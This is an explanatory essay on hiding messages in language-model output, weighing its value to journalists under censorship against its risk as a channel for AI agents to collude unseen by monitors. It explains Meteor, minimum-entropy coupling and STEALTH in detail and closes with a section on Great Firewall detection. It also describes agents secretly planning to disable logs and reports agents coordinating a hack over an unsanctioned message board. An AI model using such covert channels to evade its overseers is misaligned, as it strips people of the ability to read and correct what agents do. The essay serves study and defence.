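# Covert text channels: a tool for dissidents and a risk of AI collusion

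## What covert text is and why two camps disagree about it

Covert text looks ordinary but carries a second message that only a reader with the right secret can find. Hiding messages inside ordinary-looking material is called steganography. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) traces the practice back to Herodotus, who told how a warning of Xerxes' hostile intentions reached the Greeks under the wax of a writing tablet. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have changed the prospects for covert text because they produce fluent text by a process that a computer can control exactly.

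Suppose a journalist works in a country that jails people for reporting deaths in police custody, and she wants to send an editor abroad the name of a man who died that way. She sends the editor a chat message about a cousin's wedding and encodes the name in her choice of words. An official who reads the message sees only news of a wedding. Now suppose a company has two AI agents working on its software. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running programs and sending messages, often without a person approving each step. One agent sends the other a status report saying that the tests pass and two bugs remain. The wording also encodes a plan to switch off the logs their supervisors rely on, but a supervisor who reads the report sees nothing unusual in it.

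The same method could produce both messages. A test that exposed the agents' plan from the wording alone would probably expose the journalist too.

### Encryption and steganography

Encryption turns a message into characters that nobody can read without a key, a secret piece of data used to encrypt and decrypt it. But anyone watching the line can still see that two people are exchanging something they want to keep private, and often that is all the watcher needs to know. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of a soldier who is discovered exchanging encrypted messages with a hostile government. They also mention a British police force that found encrypting its radios was not enough, because criminals noticed encrypted signals nearby and reacted to them.

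Steganography hides the existence of a secret message. *Cover text* is ordinary text with nothing hidden in it, and *stegotext* is text of the same kind that carries a hidden message. If the method works, an observer without the key cannot tell the two apart. People usually encrypt the message first and then hide the result.

Demand for ways to hide messages has tended to rise when encryption comes under pressure. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) attributed the sudden interest in information hiding to both copyright marking and government moves to restrict encryption. *STEALTH* (Fleshman, 2026) notes that censors increasingly flag or block traffic that merely looks encrypted.

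People in power have also used hidden marks. According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Margaret Thatcher apparently became so irritated by leaks of cabinet documents in the 1980s that she had the government's word processors encode each user's identity in the spacing between words, so she could trace disloyal ministers.

### The prisoners' problem

The standard model of covert text is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, published in 1983. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. The warden, Willie, reads every letter between them and will put them both in solitary confinement if he finds an encrypted message. So they must hide their plans in letters that he will find innocent and pass on. Researchers assume that Willie knows exactly how the hiding method works but doesn't have the key that Alice and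 Bob agreed on beforehand.

That assumption about Willie is prudent because a censor can download any published program, and a method that is safe only while its procedure stays secret fails for every user once one of them reveals it.

The jail stood in for a problem in nuclear arms control. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recalls that in 1978 the United States was considering a scheme that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages would have carried digital signatures that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. Simmons discovered that the signatures could carry extra information that nobody would detect. Ten bits, leaked one or two at a time, are enough to identify one silo in a thousand.

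Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains the trick with a one-bit example. The host country believes the sender has one secret encryption key, but the sender has two. Either key turns a given message into a valid coded version, and both versions decode to the same innocent text. The host decodes what it receives, finds exactly what the parties agreed on, and lets it through. The intended receiver also checks which version arrived, since one stands for 0 and the other for 1. Simmons called this channel "subliminal" because it was undetectable even though it was in the open. Most later methods for hiding messages in text also rely on the sender having several equally acceptable ways to say something, so that the choice among them can carry information.

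The warden in this case was a government guarding its missile sites against an inspector who might cheat. Few people would side with the prisoners, but the mathematics is the same whichever side one takes.

### Two wardens

A state censor's role closely resembles Willie's. The censor reads messages, or has software read them, and punishes senders who seem to be hiding something. The journalist and her editor need a key, which they would normally exchange in advance, in person or over a line they trust, though Anderson and Petitcolas argue that versions without a prior shared secret are also possible. Some censors are *active* wardens, who alter messages as well as read them, while *passive* wardens only read. One twentieth-century postal censor, suspecting a code, changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied by asking whether father was dead or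 deceased.

An overseer of AI agents can be in the same position. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor, which may be a person, a program or both, that watches the messages among a group of agents for unwanted behaviour. The paper defines collusion as agents coordinating in ways that depart from the system designer's intended rules, and secret collusion as collusion that the agents hide from the monitor using steganography.

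Agents too need something in common before they can hide messages from a monitor. The simplest methods require only a shared rule for encoding and another for decoding. The most secure ones also require a shared key and matching settings for how the model picks its words. Motwani and colleagues suggest that agents might settle on a simple rule without discussion by each choosing the option that seems most obvious, much as two people who lose each other in a city might both head for the main station. Agents might also agree on a code in advance. *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026) describes a test, built by researchers at the University of Oxford, in which two agents play blackjack as teammates. One counts cards and tells the other through ordinary table talk when to raise its bets, using a code they invent before each game.

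One important difference between a censor and an AI overseer is that the overseer can sometimes do something like look inside the writer's head. The stronger of the monitors that Motwani and colleagues consider has access to each agent's internal state and can rerun its computations. If overseers could rely on that kind of access, they might be able to monitor AI systems without building anything a censor could use.

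### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

The words "moved" and "postponed", for example, might be equally likely to follow "The meeting has been". Normally the software picks one at random. A sender who wants to hide a message can use one of the message's bits to make the choice instead. If she has encrypted the message first, its bits look random, so over many texts "moved" turns up as often as it would have anyway. A receiver who has the same model and the key can work out what the choices were and read the bits back.

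Real probabilities are rarely so convenient. But Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* that messages can be hidden so that stegotext and cover text follow exactly the same distribution, and neither a statistical test nor a human reader can tell them apart. The proof assumes a passive warden and an exactly known distribution of cover text. The method hides messages in machine-written text because the second assumption is natural for a language model's output but hard to meet for human writing. Christian Schroeder de Witt told Scientific American (*AI Could Smuggle Secret Messages in Memes*, 2023) that observers "might detect that there is AI-generated content" but could not tell whether it held a secret.

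The journalist's note about the wedding would have to come from a language model, so it protects her only if sending such text is unremarkable where she lives. Agents do not have this problem, because everything they write is machine-written. But the journalist can run any software she likes on her own computer, while an agent does not normally control the random draws that pick its words. It would need to imitate the procedure internally, which is hard, or have access to a tool that does it.

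### The two positions

Some people argue for undetectable messages because encryption marks out those who use it. Schroeder de Witt said in the University of Oxford's announcement of the method, *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications*, that it could be very valuable "for journalists and aid workers in countries where the act of encryption is illegal". Joanna van der Merwe, a privacy specialist at Leiden University, suggested to Scientific American that people could use it to document human rights abuses under authoritarian regimes. On this view, secret police could use a detector designed for AI agents to find people's hidden messages too, so weakening the protection for the sake of AI safety would weaken it for everyone.

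These statements describe what the method could do, and its supporters have acknowledged its limits. Schroeder de Witt warned that the police might simply find a steganography app on someone's phone, and van der Merwe said the technology does not overcome every challenge such people face.

The other camp argues that people can correct an AI system only if they can find out what it is doing, and much of what they know about agents comes from reading what the agents write. If that text could carry undetectable messages, reading it would be worse than useless, because a clean-looking record would reassure the overseer. Motwani and colleagues also give a reason to expect secret collusion even from systems with no intention to deceive. Suppose a system's score is the sum of its success at its main goal and its compliance with side conditions such as "do not commit fraud". Collusion raises the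 first part whether or not anyone notices, but lowers the second only if someone does. Say honest trading scores 10 points and collusion scores 15, minus 8 if it is noticed. Noticed collusion then scores 7 and unnoticed collusion 15, so training that rewards high scores will push the system towards colluding secretly.

The argument seems right. Secret collusion scores highest whatever the size of the penalty, although honesty beats open collusion only if the penalty exceeds the gain. But the argument leaves open whether real agents can hide messages well enough to get the 15 points, and whether they would need to. A *covert channel* is any route for passing information that those in charge of a system did not intend or do not see, and the messages need not be disguised. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI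 agents that coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 did so on an unsanctioned "message board".

A person can consistently accept both cases by holding that people have a claim to private speech and that AI agents working for a company do not. Schroeder de Witt, whose research covers both, is also the last-named author of the 2024 paper on secret collusion, which uses the perfectly secure method as its model of what colluding agents might one day use. Martin Strohmeier, of the Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse, co-authored both papers. Schroeder de Witt's Oxford lab now works on detecting collusion, and the blackjack test is part of that work.

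Fleshman, who works at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, calls his own method "dual-use" because it would serve a dissident evading censorship and an adversary running a covert channel equally well. The method lets sender and receiver use different hardware and even different models. His running example is a conversation in the comments under a news article, and he notes that the same set-up fits a chat, a forum thread or messages passed between agents.

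So the two camps disagree more about facts than about whose privacy matters. How much does hidden text help dissidents, who have other ways to get around a censor and can still be caught by other means? How much does it add to the risk from AI agents, which may be able to coordinate without it? If overseers build checks to find hidden messages between AI systems, would governments or companies use them on people?

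## How a message is hidden in text written by a language model

How useful a covert text channel is to a dissident or an AI agent depends on how hard it is to detect and how much information it can carry. When a language model writes the text, anyone running the model can estimate both fairly exactly, because they can see the probability of every possible next token.

### Two definitions of security

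Researchers have defined "undetectable" in two ways: either no test would work, or no practical test would. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, credit the stricter definition to the cryptographer Christian Cachin, who published it in 1998, and the looser one to papers from 2002, including one by Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn.

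Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden as someone choosing between two hypotheses: the text is innocent, or it carries a message. For every possible text x, let C(x) be the probability that an innocent sender produces it, and S(x) the probability that a sender with something to hide does. Cachin measures the gap between the two with a quantity called relative entropy, or the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

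KL(C, S) = Σ C(x) · ln( C(x) / S(x) )

The sum runs over all texts, and the logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match exactly and positive otherwise. The larger it is, the more evidence an average text gives the warden. A method is perfectly secure if the divergence is zero, in which case even a warden with unlimited computing power can only guess.

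Hopper, Langford and von Ahn define security with a game. The warden repeatedly chooses a secret message and submits it to a machine, which either always hides the message in a text or always discards it and returns an ordinary text. The warden then guesses which kind of machine it is. The warden's advantage is the difference between how often they answer "hidden" when the machine hides messages and how often they do when it doesn't. A method is secure if no efficient warden has more than a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the warden's work grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than one over any polynomial, so a long enough key makes success impractical. Because the warden picks the messages, a secure method must be safe for any message they might choose.

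A guarantee of this second kind, like most everyday encryption, assumes that nobody can break the underlying cipher. In practice, even perfectly secure methods usually rely on the same assumption. Perfect security requires encrypted bits that are truly random, which takes a random key as long as all the messages combined. Most people would instead use a cipher to stretch a short key, and a warden with unlimited computing power could then try every possible key.

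### An example with two tokens

Suppose that at some point in a text the model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B a probability of 0.4. The sender has encrypted her message, so each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. She could encode each bit by writing A for 0 and B for 1. This leaves no trace when the two tokens are equally likely, as "moved" and "postponed" were in the earlier example, but here she would write A 50% of the time instead of 60%.

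The divergence of this stegotext from the cover text is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020 nats, so the warden can learn almost nothing from one token. But divergences add up over independent choices, and 200 such tokens come to about 4.1 nats. (Cachin's definition takes the two distributions in the opposite order, which gives 4.0.) In a typical case, this means the hiding method is roughly 60 times as likely as honest sampling to produce the text the warden sees. The warden could also become suspicious by counting As, since an honest text would have about 120 and this one has about 100, a count that low occurring in fewer than one honest text in 300.

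A small change to the rule fixes this. When the bit is 0, the sender always writes A. When the bit is 1, she makes a private random choice, writing A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. A now appears with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, exactly as in honest text, so the divergence is zero however long the text is.

This leaves the receiver with some uncertainty. If he sees B, he knows that the bit was 1. If he sees A, the bit was probably 0, with a one in six chance that it was 1. He started with one bit of uncertainty, and on average 0.39 bits remain, so he learns about 0.61 bits from each token. Later tokens can resolve the rest.

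### Meteor

Real models have vocabularies of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the probabilities change at every step. Before language models, researchers mostly proposed that the sender keep drawing candidate tokens until one matched the next bits of the message under an agreed rule. That fails when only one token is plausible. Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues (2021), in *Meteor*, give the example of a sentence about the largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period that has reached the word "Tyrannosaurus". The next word will be "Rex", and redrawing won't produce a plausible alternative. When they tried one of these older methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, it failed to hide a 16-byte message every time.

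Their own method, Meteor, adapts to the model's token probabilities at each step. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) describes it as the first practical provably secure scheme for language models. Software normally picks a token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and looking up which token's range it falls in. In the example, a number below 0.6 gives A and anything higher gives B. Meteor replaces this random number with one made from the next bits of the message, scrambled with a mask that sender and receiver can both compute from their key. The scrambled number looks random to anyone without the key, so the tokens come out with their usual frequencies.

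The receiver runs the same model and works out which range the number fell in. If the token is B, the number was at least 0.6. Binary numbers from 0.5 up to 1 have 1 as their first digit after the point, so the receiver knows that digit and removes the mask to get one bit of the message. If the token is A, the number could have been above or below 0.5, so the receiver can't be certain of the first digit, and the sender tries the same bit again at the next token.

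She needs a fresh mask when she does so. After an A, the chance that the number began with 0 is five in six. If she used the same number again, her next choice would be biased the same way, and a warden with a copy of the model could detect the bias over many texts. With a fresh mask each time, the security proof is short. A warden who could tell Meteor's output from honest text could also tell the masks from true randomness, which cryptographers assume nobody can do.

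Meteor hides fewer bits per token than it could. In the example, only B delivers a bit, so Meteor averages 0.4 bits per token, compared with 0.61 for the repaired rule. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* attributes the loss to the constant re-masking, which discards the partial information in a token like A.

### Minimum-entropy coupling

The repaired rule is an example of a coupling, which is a table of joint probabilities with fixed totals for the rows and columns:

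| | Token A | Token B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bit 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it amounts to a coupling between the encrypted message and the cover text. This is because the totals in the bottom row are the frequencies the warden sees, and if they match those of honest text, the warden can't tell that a message is hidden.

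Many tables have the right totals, but some convey no information. If both rows are 0.3 and 0.2, the totals are still right, so the method is perfectly secure, but the token no longer depends on the bit and the receiver learns nothing. The information he receives equals the entropy of the message bits plus the entropy of the tokens, minus the joint entropy of the table. The totals fix the first two entropies, so the sender conveys the most information by choosing the table with the smallest joint entropy, which is called the minimum-entropy coupling. The receiver learns 1 + 0.97 − 1.36 = 0.61 bits from the table above, and 1 + 0.97 − 1.97 = 0 bits from the one with identical rows.

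Finding the best table for a large vocabulary is computationally intractable, but known approximations come within one bit of the smallest joint entropy. They reduce capacity somewhat but don't weaken security, because they keep the table's totals exact. To hide a whole message, the sender divides it into blocks. At each token, she couples the model's probabilities with the block the receiver is least sure of. Both of them keep the same running estimate of each block's contents, and she stops when little doubt remains about the message.

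Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tried this with 80-bit messages on GPT-2, a speech model and an image model. The measured divergence was no larger than the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic, while Meteor and two other methods showed divergences many orders of magnitude larger. The perfectly secure method also used a larger share of the available entropy than the other methods on all three models, at least with the largest block size. At that size, the coupling took about ten times as long as running the language model. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) describes the method as too slow to be practical with a full vocabulary and reports that it sometimes decodes bits incorrectly. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported an error rate below one bit in a million, which a sender can lower by using a longer text.

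Meteor has a security proof, but it still showed some divergence because programs store probabilities with a limited number of digits. A method that divides the line from 0 to 1 into ranges will therefore give some very rare tokens no range, so it can never write them, though ordinary sampling occasionally would. Fleshman cites a 2026 test that detects Meteor from this difference. Yan and colleagues list several newer methods that, like minimum-entropy coupling, leave the model's distribution unchanged at every step.

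### Why entropy limits capacity

The entropy of the next token is −Σ p · log₂ p, summed over the tokens that could come next. Thirty-two equally likely tokens give 5 bits, the 0.6/0.4 choice gives 0.97 bits, and a 0.99/0.01 choice gives only 0.08. A receiver can't learn more bits from a token than its entropy, and a perfectly secure sender can't raise that entropy, because her text must be exactly as unpredictable as text with no hidden message. The token after "Tyrannosaurus" is so predictable that it can carry almost none of the message.

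Kaptchuk and colleagues found that GPT-2's entropy varied widely from one token to the next and sometimes fell close to zero. A model they trained on the headers of web requests, which follow a rigid format, carried far less hidden information per token than a similar model trained on Wikipedia. The AI agent's status report from the first section, with its stock phrases about tests and bugs, would probably carry less per token than the journalist's gossip about a wedding.

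### When the receiver's computer differs

All these methods require the receiver to recompute the sender's probabilities exactly. A language model adds up many rounded numbers, and the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which varies between graphics chips. Fleshman ran the same models on two Nvidia chips, an H100 and an A6000, and found that their probabilities differed by about 1% per token. A difference of that size breaks these methods, because one misread token can cause errors in decoding everything after it.

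Fleshman tested two exact schemes, arithmetic coding (a 2019 method that divides the line from 0 to 1 much as Meteor does) and Discop (2023). With both, the receiver recovered every message by repeating the sender's computation on the same type of chip, but recovered none when the sender used an H100 and the receiver an A6000. Even on a single chip, a receiver who fed the finished text through the model in one pass, instead of token by token, recovered at most 1.5% of messages.

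Calculating with twice as many digits as usual restored decoding across the two chips, but it ran 2.5 to 5.5 times slower than Fleshman's own method. For models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), it also needed more memory than a 48-gigabyte graphics card has. Given enough comments, a warden with both versions of the model can work out which one wrote them, and this gives the sender away because few people run models at that precision.

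Fleshman's method, STEALTH, which appeared in November 2026, assumes that the sender's and receiver's computers will calculate different probabilities. To pick each token, the software gives every candidate a random number, divides that number by the candidate's probability, and chooses the candidate with the lowest result. Each candidate's chance of being chosen provably equals its probability. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and draws 0.9, while token B has a probability of 0.4 and draws 0.7. Their results are 0.9/0.6 = 1.50 and 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, so A is chosen. If the receiver's computer puts the probabilities at 0.59 and 0.41, the results are 1.53 and 1.71, and A is still chosen. The receiver's computer can choose a different token only when the results are nearly tied, and the error then affects only that token.

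At each point in the text, the key and a small piece of the message together determine the random number assigned to each candidate token, and the sender uses these numbers to choose the token. The receiver tries each possible value of that piece, recomputes the numbers, and checks whether they would have led to the tokens in the text. Nearly all the tokens match if the value is right, but only as many as expected by chance if it is wrong. A longer text provides more evidence, and the sender can repeat the message as many times as she needs. To a warden without the key, the choices look random, as they would in ordinary text from the model.

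In Fleshman's main tests, models from three families (Gemma, Llama and Qwen) wrote comments on 200 news articles, each hiding a message of 32 bits. Given enough text, every receiver decoded all 200 messages, including receivers that used a different chip or another company's model. How much text they needed depended on how closely the receiver's model resembled the sender's:

| Receiver's model | Decoded at the sender's normal stopping point | Tokens needed to decode all 200 |
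|---|---|---|
| Same model | 100% | 132–156 |
| Same model, compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 93.5–99.5% | 144–204 |
| Smaller model from the same family | 42–87.5% | 252–384 |
| Model from another family | 12.5–90.5% | 324–756 |

The sender writes until her own computer can decode the message from the text, then adds a small margin. She can't see how well the receiver is decoding it, so unless she knows his set-up, she has to write more than seems necessary. Fleshman concludes that people who oversee AI agents can't count on mismatched hardware or software to garble messages between agents.

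### Testing the proof

STEALTH has a proof of computational security. A warden's advantage is at most the chance of breaking two standard cryptographic functions, plus a tiny amount from rounding. Fleshman calculates that rounding would add less than 0.002 to the advantage of a warden who had seen a million 300-token messages.

The way a text ends can also leak information. Arithmetic coding, Meteor and Discop stop when the message runs out, which may be in the middle of a sentence. With STEALTH, every comment ends where the model would have ended it. But the proof assumes that the number of comments doesn't depend on the key, for example because the sender chooses it in advance. If she stops as soon as the message is readable, the number of comments can leak a little information. Fleshman puts the warden's gain at no more than about 6 percentage points, since 6% of the test messages needed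 a second comment.

Fleshman also trained four detectors to tell STEALTH's comments from ordinary model output. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The strongest detector stayed within 0.007 of 0.5. However, it reached only 0.585 at best against a deliberately crude version of arithmetic coding with known flaws, so it is too weak for its result against STEALTH to be decisive. A better-informed detector, which used the sender's own model to score each token, reached 0.67 against the crude scheme and stayed between 0.48 and 0.52 against STEALTH.

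A further test, which looked for missing rare tokens, did not flag STEALTH but did flag the standard sampling routine that many people use to produce innocent text. The experiments are most useful for checking that the program implements the mathematics correctly. No set of experiments could rule out every detector, so the general claim depends on the proof.

### The cost in words

STEALTH carried 0.19 to 0.26 bits per token for 32-bit messages and 0.37 to 0.43 for 256-bit messages. The rate is higher for longer messages because a comment has to run to its natural end, and a short message leaves much of it unused. Even for the longer messages, STEALTH uses only about 40% of the text's entropy to carry the message, because the rest provides the redundancy that lets a receiver decode it when their computer's calculation differs from the sender's. Arithmetic coding carried 0.95 to 0.99 bits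 per token for 256-bit messages, but only when the receiver's computer reproduced the sender's calculation exactly.

At 0.4 bits per token, hiding a 256-bit message takes about 640 tokens, or around 480 English words by the usual rule of thumb of three words to four tokens. Without compression, 256 bits hold only 32 characters, enough for a name and a date. A 32-bit message holds four characters and takes between 120 and 170 tokens.

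Compressing a message before hiding it shortens the stegotext. When Kaptchuk and colleagues used the language model itself to compress an English message for Meteor, the stegotext shrank by about half. Two parties who have already agreed on a list of possible messages need far less text still. Ten bits were enough to pick out one of Simmons's thousand missile silos, and would also be enough to pick one of a thousand plans that two AI agents had in common. Low capacity is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to reporting news than to giving a signal.

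Text of ordinary length is too short to hide a photograph or document. Other media can hide more, though perhaps less than some reports suggest. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues estimated that 30 seconds of machine-generated voicemail could hide 225 kilobytes, a figure repeated in Scientific American's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*. But they report an entropy of 0.35 bits per token for that speech. If a token is one audio sample, as the estimate implies, then 30 seconds at 24,000 samples a second can hide at most 252,000 bits, or about 32 kilobytes. They probably meant kilobits. Hiding 225 kilobits in text at STEALTH's rate would take more than half a million tokens.

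### What the proofs leave open

All these proofs compare stegotext with ordinary output from a particular model. They don't show that the text resembles human writing, and Kaptchuk and colleagues list this first among the limits of their work. Perfect security for human writing would need a model that gives the probability of every sentence a person might write. "For human-generated text, this is not feasible," Cachin told the science magazine Quanta. Jessica Fridrich, who studies hidden data in digital media at Binghamton University, agreed that nobody will ever have such a model, but thought that the spread of machine-generated material could make up for it, since "everything depends on what will be typical."

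A warden who can recognise machine-written text can therefore narrow the search to people who send it, without detecting a hidden message. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that what counts as typical also changes with time and place, which makes it harder for senders to imitate typical text and for wardens to spot unusual text.

The proofs also assume that the warden reads the text without changing it. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) notes that swapping in a few synonyms destroys a Meteor message. *STEAD* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that in methods that write token by token, one altered token spoils all the later ones. For the same reason, the sender can't tidy up an awkward sentence before she posts it.

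With the older methods, sender and receiver must share a key and also agree on the model, the prompt and the settings. STEALTH is less strict about the model, but the two still have to agree on how to build each prompt and how long the message will be. For people who share no key, Kaptchuk and colleagues adapted a public-key method, in which the receiver publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret. Hiding 16 bytes this way took 2.3 to 13.6 kilobytes of text, depending on how cautious the settings were. With the most cautious settings, a desktop computer with a graphics card needed nearly 13 minutes. Kaptchuk's team suggests using such a method once, to send a key, and then switching to a faster one.

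Finally, the proofs cover only the text itself. They don't cover the change in habits if two people who rarely write to each other begin exchanging 480-word messages about weddings. They also don't cover a search of the phone, where the model would be hard to pass off as a messaging app. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up at least 3.5 gigabytes even after compression to 4 bits per parameter. Encoding has also been slow on phones. In 2021 Kaptchuk and colleagues needed about 7 seconds to encode a message on a desktop with a graphics card, 41 seconds on a laptop, and nearly 8 minutes on a simulated iPhone X with a cut-down version of GPT-2. Hardware has improved since then, but Yan and colleagues found in 2026 that the field still lacked ready-to-use software.

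## How censors detect and block hidden communication

A state censor usually starts with checks that take less work than reading every message, as the warden does in the prisoners' problem. It looks at where the traffic is going, what pattern it follows, and how the computer at the other end behaves. A message hidden in a chat about a wedding can easily pass some of these checks, but it may not get through if the censor has cut the connection.

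### Addresses and domain names

To open a website, a computer looks up the numerical address for the site's domain name, then connects to it. A censor can interfere with both steps. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's national filtering system, the Great Firewall, blocks addresses, injects false answers to lookups, and reads the domain name that a browser reveals when it opens a secure connection. ChinaFile's *Censorship* explains that the filtering machines sit throughout the country's internet backbone and inside internet providers' networks.

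People get around these blocks by connecting to an unblocked server that fetches the forbidden page for them. The server may belong to a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts the user's traffic and hides its final destination, or to Tor, a network that passes traffic through several relays to conceal who is talking to whom. Censors therefore try to find these servers.

A censor can block or monitor a chat service even when the messages sent through it are hidden in ordinary text. If a journalist's editor uses a foreign chat service that her government blocks, she needs a way to reach the service before she can send him anything. If they both use a permitted service, the censor can still see that they are in contact. *Inside the Great Firewall Part 2*, an analysis of leaked files by the security company DomainTools, describes logs that link users' sessions to device identifiers and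 to the remote addresses they contact.

### Tools that imitate other programs

In the early 2010s, several developers tried to disguise forbidden traffic as a popular application that censors would be reluctant to block. *The Parrot is Dead* (Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, 2013) tested three of these tools. SkypeMorph made Tor traffic look like a Skype video call, StegoTorus imitated Skype or ordinary web browsing, and CensorSpoofer imitated an internet phone call. The researchers compared the tools' traffic with that of the genuine programs, and sometimes dropped or altered packets (the small units in which a network carries data) to see how each program reacted.

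SkypeMorph and StegoTorus reproduced the packet sizes and timings of a real Skype call and passed tests of those statistics. But neither tool opened the second connection that a real call uses to control the first, and both left out a header field that genuine Skype data packets contain. Researchers listed seven kinds of passive check for Skype imitations, of which SkypeMorph failed four and StegoTorus failed six. Some of these checks needed so few resources that someone controlling a single Wi-Fi access point could have run them.

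Improved versions could add the missing parts, including a fake control connection, but they would still fail if the censor interfered with the call. Dropping a few packets from a real Skype call causes a burst of activity on the control connection, probably because the two ends are renegotiating the quality of the call. Closing the control connection ends the call immediately. A fake control connection doesn't control the call, so dropping packets would cause no burst of activity on it, and closing it would not end the call.

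StegoTorus's imitation web server replayed recorded responses, so when researchers requested a page that didn't exist, it reported success instead of an error. Its PDF files also lacked the table that lists where each object in the file is. CensorSpoofer had a flaw that its developers couldn't fix. It forged the address of an uninvolved computer, so if a censor called that address to check, the tool never received the call.

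Houmansadr and colleagues concluded that imitation was fundamentally flawed. A censor needs to find only a few discrepancies, while the tool has to copy a particular version of a program, including its bugs. A partial imitation may be riskier than none, since spotting plain Tor traffic took more analysis than spotting a bad copy of Skype. They recommended running the real application and hiding the data inside it, as a system called FreeWave did with genuine Skype calls. The paper influenced the developer Kadianakis (2013), who proposed building tools around a real browser and web server in a message to a Tor mailing list, *Research paper "The Parrot is Dead"*.

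The methods in the previous section partly follow this advice, because the text they produce is genuine model output. But a sender who passes that text off as her own writing is again relying on imitation. Her habits can also expose her. Houmansadr and colleagues point out that Skype users make only a few calls at a time, so a tool making hundreds would stand out however well it imitated each call.

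### Traffic that looks like nothing

Other developers stopped imitating other protocols. They used protocols such as Shadowsocks, VMess and Obfs4, which encrypt every byte, including the headers, so that a censor has no pattern to search for. On 6 November 2021, two days before an important Communist Party meeting opened, users in China reported that the firewall was blocking their Shadowsocks and VMess servers. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (Wu, Sippe and colleagues, 2023) explains how the firewall recognised this traffic.

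The researchers sent specially prepared data from rented servers in Beijing to servers they controlled in San Francisco and recorded what arrived. The firewall blocked only some of the connections that matched its rules, so they tried each piece of data up to 25 times. In one experiment, each message consisted of a single byte repeated 100 times, and they tested all 256 possible bytes. Forty of the bytes triggered blocking, and all forty had exactly four 1s and four 0s among their eight bits. The thirty other bytes with four of each were not blocked, and all of them were printable characters, such as letters, digits and punctuation marks. The firewall apparently blocked data with about as many 1s as 0s, as random data has, but allowed anything that looked like readable text.

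Further tests gave the full set of rules. The firewall examined the first packet of data from the user's computer and let the connection continue if any of the following was true:

- The packet averaged 3.4 or fewer 1s per byte, or 4.6 or more. Random data averages about 4.
- The first six bytes were printable characters.
- More than half of all the bytes were printable.
- More than 20 printable bytes came in a row.
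- The opening bytes matched those of TLS or HTTP, the protocols for secure and unencrypted web traffic.

It blocked everything else, dropping whatever the user sent to the same port on that server for up to three minutes. The rules were so crude that a first packet of plain Chinese text could trigger the block, because Chinese characters in the usual encodings didn't count as printable.

China used the rules sparingly. Wu and colleagues got clear results for 5.5 million addresses sampled across the internet, and 98% were unaffected. The affected addresses belonged to data centres that rent out servers, where people often set up proxies. Even at those addresses, each matching connection had only a 26.3% chance of triggering a block. The researchers suggest that limiting the rules this way saved computing power and blocked less innocent traffic, while the three-minute block still made a proxy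 hard to use.

Researchers estimated the collateral damage, meaning the legitimate traffic that a censor blocks along with its target, by applying the firewall's blocking rules to a copy of the traffic at the University of Colorado Boulder, where they expected little or no circumvention. The rules would have blocked 9.7 million of 1.7 billion connections, or about 0.6%. Many of these connections were probably false alarms, because some opening bytes recurred hundreds of thousands of times, which wouldn't happen with truly random data. The 0.6% estimate is for one American campus and assumes that the firewall inspects every connection. The actual damage in China was probably much smaller because the blocking was narrowly targeted.

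Once the researchers knew the rules, they got around them by starting each connection with six printable characters. They shared this method with developers on 13 January 2022, and three of them had added it to their software by the next day. The method still worked in February 2023. Another fix added enough extra 1s or 0s to move the average outside the blocked range.

In a later talk, Wu reported that this form of blocking stopped on 15 March 2023, and that China had started blocking based on TLS in October 2022, shortly before a party congress. GFW Report's *The Great Firewall of China Has Evolved its QUIC Censorship Capabilities*, an announcement of a 2025 paper, reports that the firewall now also blocks QUIC connections to particular domains in real time. QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic, encrypts even its opening packets, but anyone who sees one can work out the key, as the firewall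 does. Russia has also blocked Shadowsocks and VMess, according to a report cited in *CenShaper* (2026), a paper on disguising proxy traffic.

None of the five rules would have caught a message hidden in the wording of an online comment. The comment would normally travel over a TLS connection, which the firewall exempted, and anyone who decrypted the traffic would find readable text.

### Probing a suspected server

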